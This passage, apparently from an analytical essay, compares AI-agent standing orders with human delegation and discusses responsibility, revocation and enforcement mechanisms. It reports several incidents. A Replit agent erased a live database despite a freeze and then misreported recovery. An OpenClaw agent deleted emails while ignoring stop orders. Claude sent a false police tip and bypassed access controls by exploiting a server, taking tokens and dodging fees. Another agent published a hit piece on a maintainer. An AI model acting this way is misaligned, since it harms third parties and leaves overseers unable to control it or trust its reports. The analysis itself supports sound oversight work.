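| Escalation | If a data source is unavailable, or a figure is more than two standard deviations from normal | Which past weeks count as normal |
| Steps | Collect the figures, compare them with last week and the targets, write the report, deliver a summary, log completion | Whether anyone reads the log |
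| Prohibitions | Do not send reports to external parties, change the source data, or skip delivery because the figures look bad | Whether a contractor is an external party |

The order is better than the purchasing manager's instruction about late suppliers because it specifies when the agent should stop and ask. The ban on skipping bad news is also sensible. But two of the order's lines can conflict. If sales fall by half, the agent should escalate because the figure is unusual, but it should also deliver the report even though the figure looks bad. The agent has to decide whether the stakeholders see the figure at 4 p.m. or after the owner has checked it.

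The numerical limit may also produce too many alerts. A figure that follows a bell curve falls more than two standard deviations from its average about 4.6 per cent of the time by chance. A report with ten unrelated figures would therefore trigger the escalation rule in more than a third of weeks, even if nothing was wrong. Commander Benson's reporting distance similarly required too many calls in heavy traffic, and his officers dealt with this by not calling him.

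Other examples in the manual set clearer limits. An agent that processes financial records must alert the owner at once about any item above $500, ask about transactions it doesn't recognise, and report a failure after two retries instead of guessing. An agent that monitors computers may restart a failed service on its own, but must escalate if the restart fails twice. These rules work well because a program can easily count dollars and restarts.

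### How the order reaches the agent

A language model has no memory of earlier sessions unless the software around it supplies one. OpenClaw therefore inserts a file called AGENTS.md into the model's input at the start of every session, and the manual recommends writing standing orders there. Owners with long orders can keep them in a separate file and refer to it from AGENTS.md. The manual warns owners not to assume the agent will remember instructions given only in conversation.

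The file also loads when somebody starts the agent from a script to do a single job, unless they turn this off. An agent started only to rename photographs could therefore have the owner's permission to process financial records.

A separate scheduler starts the work. Without a schedule, according to the manual, standing orders "become suggestions". In the manual's email example, the scheduler messages the agent at 8 a.m. every weekday with an instruction to sort the inbox under its standing orders. The run may last up to 300 seconds, and the agent reports the result to the owner's phone.

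Because the order and the schedule are separate, an owner who wants to withdraw the authority has to remove both. If the owner deletes only the order, the scheduler will keep prompting the agent each morning to follow instructions that no longer exist. Deleting only the schedule leaves an order that the agent will still read at the start of every session, saying it is in charge of the inbox.

### What the format leaves out

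The format has no line for an expiry date. The manual advises owners to update their orders as their needs change, but an order that nobody updates stays in force. The only time limit in its examples is on the owner's review of the agent's work. The owner reviews all of the agent's social media posts for the first 30 days, after which the agent has "standing approval" to publish. The agent gets this approval even if it has written no good posts, whereas Utah requires Doctronic to complete 250 renewals in each group of drugs before doctors stop approving every one.

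The order also has no line for the person responsible. The manual refers to an "owner", which is clear enough when one person runs the agent at home. In a company, the owner may change jobs, as the purchasing manager did, and the order does not show who takes over.

The manual requires the agent to carry out each task, verify the result and report it, and recommends that owners read its logs once a week, but nobody has to accept or reject what the agent has done. An American doctor has to sign for each treatment that a nurse gives under a standing order, and can reject it. The agent's verification will catch a missing file or an undelivered message, but it is less likely to catch a misunderstanding, because an agent that misread the order will probably check its work against the same misreading.

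Owners could add all three lines themselves, since an order is only text, but people tend to fill in only the fields a form provides.

### When nobody answers at an approval gate

None of the four parts of an OpenClaw standing order covers what the agent should do when the owner doesn't reply. Suppose an agent paying invoices at 3 a.m. reaches one that requires the owner's consent, and the owner is asleep. Waiting may hold up all the later payments, and abandoning the job may leave the accounts half finished. Paying without consent would defeat the purpose of the approval gate.

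In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second AI model reviews risky actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or unauthorised, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the run if it has no way to reach one. This is safe, but an overnight job may end early. Similarly, the nurses in Cincinnati stopped giving children painkillers because a required approval was too hard to get.

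Builders may also overestimate how often an unattended agent will stop. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, lists the belief that such an agent "still pauses for a permission prompt before anything risky" as a common misunderstanding. Those prompts are part of the interactive program. When a schedule starts an agent through a company's own code, the agent asks for permission only if the company has built that step. The slides also warn programmers never to treat an operator's absence as permission.

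Late answers also cause problems. In one example from the slides, an agent prepares a make-up quiz for one student. A teacher approves that exact quiz, for that student, at stated times, provided the student has not already attempted it. If any of these details changes before the quiz is published, the system must stop and prepare a new request. An owner who wakes up to 40 overnight requests may find that several are out of date.

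The slides' main warning is about SaaStr, a media and events business for people who run software companies. In July 2025, SaaStr was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. On the ninth day, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code, the agent ran a command on the live database that erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely reported that the data could not be restored.

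The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had a working password to the live database. An approval gate written into an OpenClaw order is also only an instruction unless another part of the system enforces it. SaaStr's experience is also a reason to distrust agents' reports, since anyone who believed this agent's report would not have tried to recover the data.

### How closely people supervise agents

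A person who is present may not be much of a check either. Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes a better test from August 2026. In sessions with 1,053 paid developers, the testers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the developers refused it. Users in general refuse about 7 per cent of all requests, so obvious danger seems to have roughly doubled the refusal rate, although the two figures come from different groups. Developers paid to take part have less to lose than people working on their own files, but ordinary users would have to be several times more careful to catch even half of such commands.

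Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that the mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. An automatic reviewer also suits unattended work because it is available at any hour.

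Even before the default changed, users were moving away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when the program still asked permission for each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

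Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. The most common reason, in 32 per cent of interruptions, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Anthropic suggests that experienced users watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

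That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't justify leaving the agent unattended. All the figures on interruptions come from interactive sessions, and the typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. A user who turns off approvals and then goes to bed is neither approving the agent's actions nor watching to interrupt them.

The agents stopped themselves too. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Claude's own classification of why it stopped gives these as the most common reasons:

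- offering a choice between approaches (35 per cent)
- gathering diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent)
- clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent)
- asking for missing passwords or access (12 per cent)
- getting approval before acting (11 per cent)

This is encouraging, because a delegate ought to ask more questions when the work is harder. But Anthropic acknowledges that the figures do not show whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments. Most of these stops also require someone to answer.

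The same research examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of the actions, and only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones, partly because nobody can approve every step of a job with thousands of steps.

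### An instruction that dropped out of memory

In 2026, instructions to AI agents failed in at least three ways: an agent lost part of its order, an order allowed too much, or an agent worked around a limit. Each problem needs a different remedy. Repeating an order more often helps an agent that has forgotten it, but not one whose order was too broad.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost control of an OpenClaw agent in February 2026. She had asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the conversation exceeded the amount of text the model could handle at once. The software then compacted the conversation, replacing its earlier parts with a shorter version that left out her instruction to wait.

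The agent began deleting emails. Yue noticed because its commands were appearing in a chat on her phone, and a screenshot described by Willison (2026) shows her trying to stop it:

- **6:00 p.m.** She asks what it is doing.
- **6:01 p.m.** She tells it, "Do not do that".
- **6:02 p.m.** She tells it to stop and do nothing.
- **6:03 p.m.** She types "STOP OPENCLAW".

The agent kept going. One of its notes read, "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

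Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) writes that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. Yue took the blame and called it a "rookie mistake".

That seems too harsh. She had tested the agent first and told it to ask before acting, which is more than many users do. But she tested it on a small inbox, and the failure occurred only in a large one, so weeks of success were poor evidence about the real task.

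After compaction, the agent still had its task but had lost the instruction to ask first. Human assistants forget instructions too, but one who remembered that the boss wanted the inbox tidied would probably also remember having to ask, or would at least hesitate before deleting thousands of messages. Compaction can remove a condition and leave no sign of it, so the agent has no reason to doubt its authority. A rule to escalate when in doubt would not have helped, just as it did not help when Sarah Coppock was sure she had identified the right ship.

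Writing the instruction in AGENTS.md, as the manual advises, would have made it less likely to disappear. It would not have solved the second problem, that Yue's orders to stop had no effect. In agency law, a principal can end a delegate's authority by telling the delegate. Yue told her agent to stop at least three times, but it stopped only when she reached the machine. She could intervene because she was watching the chat, and nobody would have been watching if the deletions had begun at 3 a.m.

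### Orders that allowed too much

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model that Anthropic was testing, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder through their website. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the site had given no description of a killer. It asked the police to get in touch but left no name or contact details.

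Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had given it no rule about ordinary forms.

The model may well have followed all these instructions as it understood them. Leaving the name and contact fields empty fits the ban on personal data. Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone.

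The order had two faults. It relied on a list of prohibitions, so it permitted anything its writers had not thought of. It also left the model to judge what counted as "destructive", and a false murder tip destroys nothing in the sense a programmer would probably have in mind. A temporary worker given the same instructions would almost certainly have known not to send the tip. Employers rely on that kind of common sense when they write short instructions, but Anthropic could not do so here.

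The tip did little harm because the website marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. The police say this happened on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". The police called the delay "unacceptable".

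The wait after 28 September is the hardest part to defend. Anthropic needed time to work out why the model had sent the tip, but it could have called the police right away to tell them to ignore it. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those nine or ten days looking for a witness who did not exist.

Anthropic's staff have run into the same problem with much shorter instructions. In one example, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (old working copies of code). The agent issued a command to delete copies on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. A bank with two payees called Smith has to ask which one the customer means, and an agent should likewise ask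 which item the user means before deleting anything.

An order can also be too broad because its author wrote very little. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain it, rejected the change. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him by name, as Willison (2026) reported at the time in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. According to 404 Media, the post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of having decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

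Shambaugh was the one who noticed. The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and apologised. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. The operator said they had not commissioned the post or read it before it appeared.

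No independent evidence confirms this, and people have written posts and passed them off as the work of AI agents. If it is true, the operator had authorised the agent to contribute code, not to attack a volunteer. But the operator had also given it its own accounts and a schedule, with very little supervision, so it could publish whatever it wrote.

The operator took one precaution, running the agent on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's own files but not Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several companies, which would have made it harder for any one company to notice what the agent was doing. The operator's anonymous apology is better than silence, but it leaves Shambaugh without a known person to hold responsible.

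### Agents that worked around a limit

The false tip was one of several incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In most of the others, Claude worked around an obstacle.

| What stood in the way | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| It could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis | It found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there |
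| A local government's map protected its data with access tokens, which work like passwords | It found working tokens in the map's settings file and sent requests straight to the server |
| A state agency charged a fee for access to its database | It took a token from the agency's public dashboard and searched the database without paying |
| Its tool for fetching web pages had limits | It used link-shortening services to get around them |

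Anthropic described the cases' impact as minimal. It calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot finish a task as given. Claude also submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped first.

Users often want agents to be persistent. An agent that gave up whenever a web page failed to load would be useless for overnight work, and OpenClaw's manual includes an instruction to try again with "adjusted approach" after a failure. But an agent trying to finish a task can mistake a restriction meant to keep it out for a fault such as a broken link, because both stop the work.

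A more carefully written scope would not be enough to prevent these cases. The researcher whose project needed the state agency's data had no right to take it without paying, so could not have authorised Claude to do so. As in the Brineys' case, a principal cannot give a delegate a right that the principal does not have. Other people had also set the limits, and the person giving the instruction may not have known about them.

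Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the incidents it disclosed in July and September, which occurred during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic reported that Claude never stopped trying to solve its assigned exercises, although in some cases it tried to stop the task. When researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might do real harm and attacked anyway. So an agent can stay within its assignment and still do something its principal would have forbidden.

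Other companies have had similar trouble. OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models in September, according to Fortune.

After its October review, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains Claude, but accepts that training alone is not yet enough. Its new monitoring tools blocked all the cases it described. This test was necessary but fairly easy, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like and the next agent may find a different workaround.

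Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight organisation Transluce, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent checks. The Philadelphia case supports his argument. The police had the false tip in their records for more than eleven weeks, but it looked like any other spam, and only Anthropic could have told them who sent it.

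## How the cases assign responsibility

Anthropic had to explain the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, although none of its employees had chosen to send it. In most of the older cases, someone also answers for an act they did not choose at the time. The table gives each case's answers to the six questions about the cancelled packaging contract.

| Case | Who authorised it? | Who judged the trigger? | Who had to refuse or escalate? | Who answers? | Who checks afterwards? | How does the authority end? |
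|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's standing orders | The captain | The officer of the deck | The officer, by calling the captain | The captain, and the officer for her own conduct | Investigators, after an accident | The captain withdraws the orders |
| Soldier's rules on opening fire | The army, within the criminal law | The soldier | The soldier | The soldier, in a criminal court | Police and courts | The danger passes |
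| Patriot in automatic mode | The commanders who chose the mode | The computer | The operator, by stopping the shot | Unsettled | An Army board of inquiry | Someone changes the mode or revokes the authority to fire |
| American hospital order | Medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders | The nurse | The nurse, if the patient does not fit the order | The nurse for following the order, the hospital for its content | The responsible doctor, by signing | No fixed date, but regular reviews |
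| British patient group direction | A pharmacist, a doctor or dentist, and an authorised organisation | The professional who signed it | The same professional | The same professional | Auditors, from the records | On a date within three years |
| Bank payment | The customer | The bank's computer, or the payee | The bank, in a few cases | Whoever the payment rules name | The customer | The customer cancels |
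| Spring gun | The owners | A wire on a doorknob | Nobody | The owners | Nobody | The owners take it down |
| Trading program | The trading firm | The program | Nobody | The firm | The exchange's staff, the next day | The firm switches it off |
| OpenClaw standing order | The owner | The scheduler and the AI agent | The agent, if the order says so | The owner, and perhaps the provider | The owner, if they read the log | The owner removes both the order and the schedule |

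In four of these cases, a person on the spot judged whether the trigger had occurred, and that person was also responsible for refusing or escalating. Where a device determined this, the duty to refuse was assigned to someone else, to the device itself, or to no one.

### Five ways to assign responsibility

Under US Navy regulations, responsibility stays with the principal, the captain, who is also a delegate of more senior officers. A captain who departs from orders does so "upon his or her own responsibility" and must immediately tell the officer who gave the orders (Department of the Navy, 2014).

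A soldier who opens fire is personally responsible for the decision and cannot use the Yellow Card as an excuse. A British nurse or pharmacist who supplies a drug under a patient group direction is also personally responsible, and the pharmacist cannot shift the blame to an assistant. Each of them judged the case in person, so a court or regulator can ask them why they acted.

American hospitals also have a doctor accept or reject the treatment afterwards. By signing, the doctor becomes responsible for what happens next, but this does not relieve the nurse of responsibility.

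Payment law often assigns losses by rule, regardless of who was at fault. A company can be left to bear the loss from a theft even if it guarded its codes carefully, and a British bank must refund a mistaken direct debit even if the payee made the mistake.

Courts treat a person who sets a spring gun as if they had been there and fired it. The Supreme Court of Iowa cited a Virginia case in which a spring gun in a shoe repair shop killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked front door. The shop's owner would have had no excuse for shooting the policeman in person.

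### Compensation, deterrence, correction and blame

Several of these methods can apply to the same event. After the Fitzgerald collision, the Navy dismissed the captain as the principal, and a court-martial convicted Sarah Coppock for her own conduct. U.S. 7th Fleet announced that it had also held other officers and sailors on watch accountable.

Compensatory and punitive damages can coexist because they serve different purposes. Part of Marvin Katko's award compensated him for his injury, while the punitive damages were meant to punish the Brineys and deter other owners. The court remarked that a victim receives a punitive award "simply because there is no one else to receive it".

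Correcting a mistake often requires looking beyond the person who made it. The National Transportation Safety Board named the bridge team's failure to avoid the Crystal early enough as the probable cause of the collision, according to Stars and Stripes' *National Transportation Safety Board report echoes Navy’s findings on Fitzgerald collision*. But the board's four recommendations all went to organisations, three to the Navy and one to the container ship's operator, as gCaptain's *NTSB Issues Safety Recommendations in USS Fitzgerald Collision Investigation* reports. Punishing Coppock would not have taught the next officer of the deck the collision rules, and two of the recommendations to the Navy concerned training and qualifications.

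Blame depends much more than compensation does on what a person knew and intended. Clegg's lawyers went to the House of Lords over whether his crime was murder or manslaughter, a distinction that didn't affect how Karen Reilly died. A court deciding only whether to compensate her family would have had less need to settle that question.

Learning from what happened can conflict with holding people responsible for it. Compelling soldiers to give statements after Bloody Sunday produced prompt reports but hindered later prosecutions. If a hospital disciplined a nurse every time a doctor rejected a treatment, doctors would hesitate to get colleagues into trouble, and the hospital would soon have fewer rejections to learn from.

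### What decides which method applies

Responsibility depends heavily on how much judgment the order leaves to whoever carries it out. A bank paying a customer's rent by standing order makes almost no judgments, so there is little reason to hold it responsible if the customer forgot to cancel. A soldier has to judge whether a car is a threat, so it is reasonable to ask him to defend his decision.

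It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. A bank can return money, so a rule can settle the loss later. A doctor's signature is useful while the patient is still on the ward and the treatment can change. Neither repayment nor a signature helps someone killed by a soldier or a Patriot missile, so the law has to rely on limits beforehand and punishment afterwards.

Punishment works only on someone who can suffer it or change their behaviour because of it. Coppock could lose pay and Clegg could go to prison, but nobody could punish the Brineys' shotgun. When a device acts, responsibility therefore falls on the person who set it, and that person may be liable even before anyone gets hurt. Iowa, for example, makes it a crime to set such a gun.

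These factors do not fully explain how responsibility is assigned. American and British nurses give similar medicines, with similar risks, and can lose their licences for similar mistakes. Yet American hospitals rely on a doctor's later signature, while British clinics rely on the individual professional. Legislatures can therefore choose to assign responsibility differently even when the facts are much the same.

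### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that none of these methods can deal fairly with machines that learn. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an act only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose to do something else. Responsibility therefore requires both knowledge and control.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has both. The operator answers while the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers when it does not. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.
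3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control a particular act.
4. Human supervision often cannot restore control. The machine may be too fast to follow, or people may be using it precisely because no expert is available.
5. It is therefore unjust to hold the manufacturer or the operator responsible for such an act, and the machine cannot take their place.

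One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns how people move around an office tower. An executive waits half an hour for it on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own program since leaving the factory, and that anything that learns by trial and error must sometimes make errors.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for such deaths, and he considers three candidates.

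The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they cannot control what it learns afterwards. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow thinks it is also unfair to hold the commander who sent the aircraft responsible if the aircraft really chooses its own target, because someone or something else made that choice. The commander seems a better candidate than the programmers because a commander who fires artillery answers for shells that land in the wrong place, but a shell does not choose its target.

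The last candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow argues that we can punish only something that can suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Damaging an aircraft's circuits does not meet that standard. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

Sparrow compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who makes decisions that no commander controls but is too young to be held responsible for them. He argues that using the weapon would be unfair to its victims if nobody is held responsible, and to the commander if the commander is. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still more like artillery than like child soldiers.

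### Whether the choice to delegate fills the gap

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but the argument for a responsibility gap is much weaker for liability. The law already makes employers pay for harm they neither foresaw nor controlled, and a legislature could make the owner of a learning lift pay in the same way, so any gap would concern blame.

The main reply is that responsibility comes from the earlier choice to delegate. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group who lets an AI agent handle her correspondence, which it does at a rate of dozens of items an hour. By repeatedly declining meetings, the agent gradually cuts a student off from supervision. The group head did not foresee this and could not have checked every message, but she could have told the agent to protect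 students' meetings and looked for patterns in what it declined.

Baum and colleagues hold that this earlier opportunity to take precautions makes her answerable, even if she took every reasonable one. She owes the student an explanation, and she is open to blame unless she can show that the agent was right to decline the meetings or that its mistake was not her fault. The company that supplied the agent may be fully answerable too, since one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

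The earlier cases support this reply. The European Court faulted the planners at Gibraltar for what they did before the shooting, and the best case against Commander Benson rests on decisions he made before going to bed. Sparrow's own comparison also supports it, since most people would blame a commander for arming children precisely because he cannot control what they do next.

But the reply is weaker when the earlier choice was reasonable. Suppose the commander had tested the aircraft thoroughly and had no reason to expect it to attack soldiers who were surrendering. The commander could give reasons for using it, but not for the bombing. Sparrow thinks the dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they did it. Liability without fault might get the relatives some money, but it would not show that anyone deserved blame. Baum and colleagues likewise treat compensation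 as a separate question.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing voluntarily accepts responsibility for whatever a military robot does. A general who did this would have a strong reason to be careful about where the robots went. The promise could also oblige the general to explain a bombing and make amends, but it could not make the general guilty of it, just as a mother does not become guilty of her son's theft by offering to go to prison for it.

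The importance of this remaining gap is less clear. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, thinks such gaps need not worry us much. In Matthias's example of a harmless gap, a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

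The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often careful people get terrible results. A single terrible result resembles an accident, but if such results keep happening, people who go on using the machine know what it does and can no longer say they were careful. This tends to close the responsibility gap for later harms, though not for harm to the first victims.

When an AI agent causes harm, victims may find too many parties who could be responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether the agent's owner, the user who prompted the act or the organisation that deployed the agent should be held responsible, and finds that current designs make responsibility neither clear nor enforceable. Assigning responsibility is harder still when agents trigger one another's actions. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a chain of responsibility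 through many agents may have no single logical end. Each party can then blame the others, even if several are at fault.

### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is hard to trace, people often blame whoever was closest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

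One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters. Newspapers mainly reported human error, meaning the operators' errors and not those of the people who designed the control room.

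In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the plane's nose when they needed to lower it, and all 228 people aboard died. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, the stall warning started again, as if lowering it were the mistake. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. Elish does not deny that the pilots made mistakes, but objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation.

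Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that anything had gone wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents. Her argument is about whom the public blames, though public perceptions can influence official reports and courts.

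The tactical director who fired a Patriot missile without meaning to fits Elish's description well. Coppock fits it much less well, because she knew a ship would pass too close and had time to call the captain. A useful test is whether the person had enough information, time and authority to prevent the harm.

The same test shows why similar rules can be fair to one person and unfair to another. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, much as the Navy makes a captain responsible for the ship. But a captain chooses the route and who stands watch, while an airline pilot does not design the autopilot or decide when to replace the sensors. When Benson complained about his ship's defects, he was in effect saying that the Navy held him responsible as a captain but gave him control closer to a pilot's.

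## Which mechanisms carry over to AI agents

Most of the mechanisms used with human delegates restrict what the delegate can do, rely on the delegate's judgement, or threaten punishment. Restrictions carry over to AI agents with little trouble. A bank that blocks payments above $500, for example, stops a careless clerk, a dishonest one and a faulty program equally well. Mechanisms that rely on judgement need changes. Punishment fails because it works only on a delegate with something to lose, such as a licence they want to keep.

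| Mechanism | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on amount and scope | Carries over | Ordinary software can block an act before it happens |
| Expiry and renewal | Carries over | Software can reject expired authority every time, though renewal still needs a person's attention |
| Revocation | Carries over with changes | Work that the agent has passed on can continue after the agent stops |
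| Bans on sub-delegation | Carries over with changes | A ceiling on what sub-agents may do is usually more practical than a ban |
| Escalation when in doubt | Carries over with changes | Agents often misjudge how likely they are to be right |
| After-the-fact authentication | Carries over with changes | Nobody can properly review hundreds of acts a day |
| Duty to refuse | Carries over with changes | An agent can refuse, but only people and companies can owe a duty |
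| Named responsibility | Carries over with changes | The name must belong to someone with real control over the agent |
| Personal punishment or loss of licence | Fails | Punishing software does not deter it, although withdrawing its permission can protect people |

### Limits that software can check

An AI agent's limits should be enforced outside the agent, so that they still hold if it misreads or loses an instruction. SaaStr's code freeze failed because nothing outside the agent enforced it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a permission system that checks each request an agent makes. It could let an agent edit proposals but not budgets, or read an employee's mailbox only from inside the company's network. The system builds on the company's existing access rules, so the company doesn't have to rewrite them for each agent.

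Permission alone does not settle whether an act is sensible. An agent that may refund customers up to $200 could issue a refund in a week when the manager wanted to approve every one. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a system called AgentBound, which compares each act with three sets of rules before it happens:

- the permissions the agent has received
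- the owner's own rules, such as when to ask for approval
- the outside service's description of the act, including whether anyone can reverse it

When the checks on an action give different results, the strictest one applies. In one example, an advertising agent has permission to launch a campaign, but the owner's rules require a review, so the agent must wait for a person to approve it. That approval cannot extend the agent's permissions. The checks depend on the quality of the rules, however, and an owner who never thought about refunds will not have written a rule about them.

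### Authority for one run at a time

AgentBound also deals with instructions that outlive their purpose. Suppose a sales director wants an agent to send a report every Friday for six months.

1. The director signs a standing delegation, which states the agent's identity, its widest permissions, the schedule and an end date. The agent cannot act on this document alone.
2. Each Friday, AgentBound checks that the standing delegation is still valid and fetches the latest version of the director's rules.
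3. It issues a task delegation for that run only, with limited permissions and a short life.
4. As the agent works, AgentBound produces a signed receipt for each act, recording the delegation and the version of the rules that applied.

If the director bans reports to contractors in April, the next Friday's run follows the new rule. A thief who copies the authority for one Friday's run can use it only briefly. The delegation expires after six months unless someone renews it, so the reports stop even if the director has left the company. The purchasing manager's instruction about late suppliers had none of these protections.

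The automatic update has a drawback that also affects clinics whose orders refer to the latest federal vaccine advice. One edit changes every later act, perhaps without anyone noticing. The director has to sign each new version, which keeps outsiders from changing the rules but does not catch a careless edit.

An end date is also only a guess at when an instruction will stop making sense. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that authority can become outdated sooner, because the agent has finished the task or the user has changed the instructions. A request that was acceptable at the start of a task may be wrong fifty steps later. The agent cancelled the packaging contract after nine months, so a one-year limit would not have prevented the cancellation, but a rule ending the agent's authority once only one supplier remained would have.

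Shorter terms catch more of these changes but require more renewals. Too many requests tire people out, and they start granting broad "remember my approval" permissions. An owner who sees only a renewal button will probably press it, but a list of what the agent did last quarter lets them make a real decision.

AgentBound's receipts let an outsider rerun the check and confirm that an act followed the rules in force at the time. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes similar records that tie each act to the person who authorised it. Such records would make it much easier to find out who authorised an act, but they are less help in deciding whether the act was right. If a clerk wrongly logs a delivery as missed, the cancellation that follows will still have a valid receipt.

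### Stopping work the agent has passed on

Human delegates are protected until they learn that their authority has been revoked, but an AI agent does not need this protection. Banks, email providers and other services can refuse its requests as soon as they learn of the revocation, even if the agent has not. Summer Yue would not have had to run to her computer if she could have told her email provider to reject the agent's deletions.

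Work that the agent has already handed to another service is harder to stop. Suppose that at 2.50 a.m. the agent schedules the cancellation notice with an outside email service for 3 a.m. At 2.55 a.m. a director of the packaging company discovers the mistake, shuts down the agent and revokes its password. The email service still sends the notice at 3 a.m.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why old authority can still have an effect even after someone has successfully cancelled the task, ended the program and revoked the password. Each of these steps closes only one route. Their protocol first stops anyone issuing new authority under the old instruction. It then sets up a barrier at every outside service to reject later acts, and accounts for each message in transit. If a service provides no evidence, the protocol reports the result as "indeterminate",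 however long the owner waits. It cannot reverse acts a service completed before its barrier went up.

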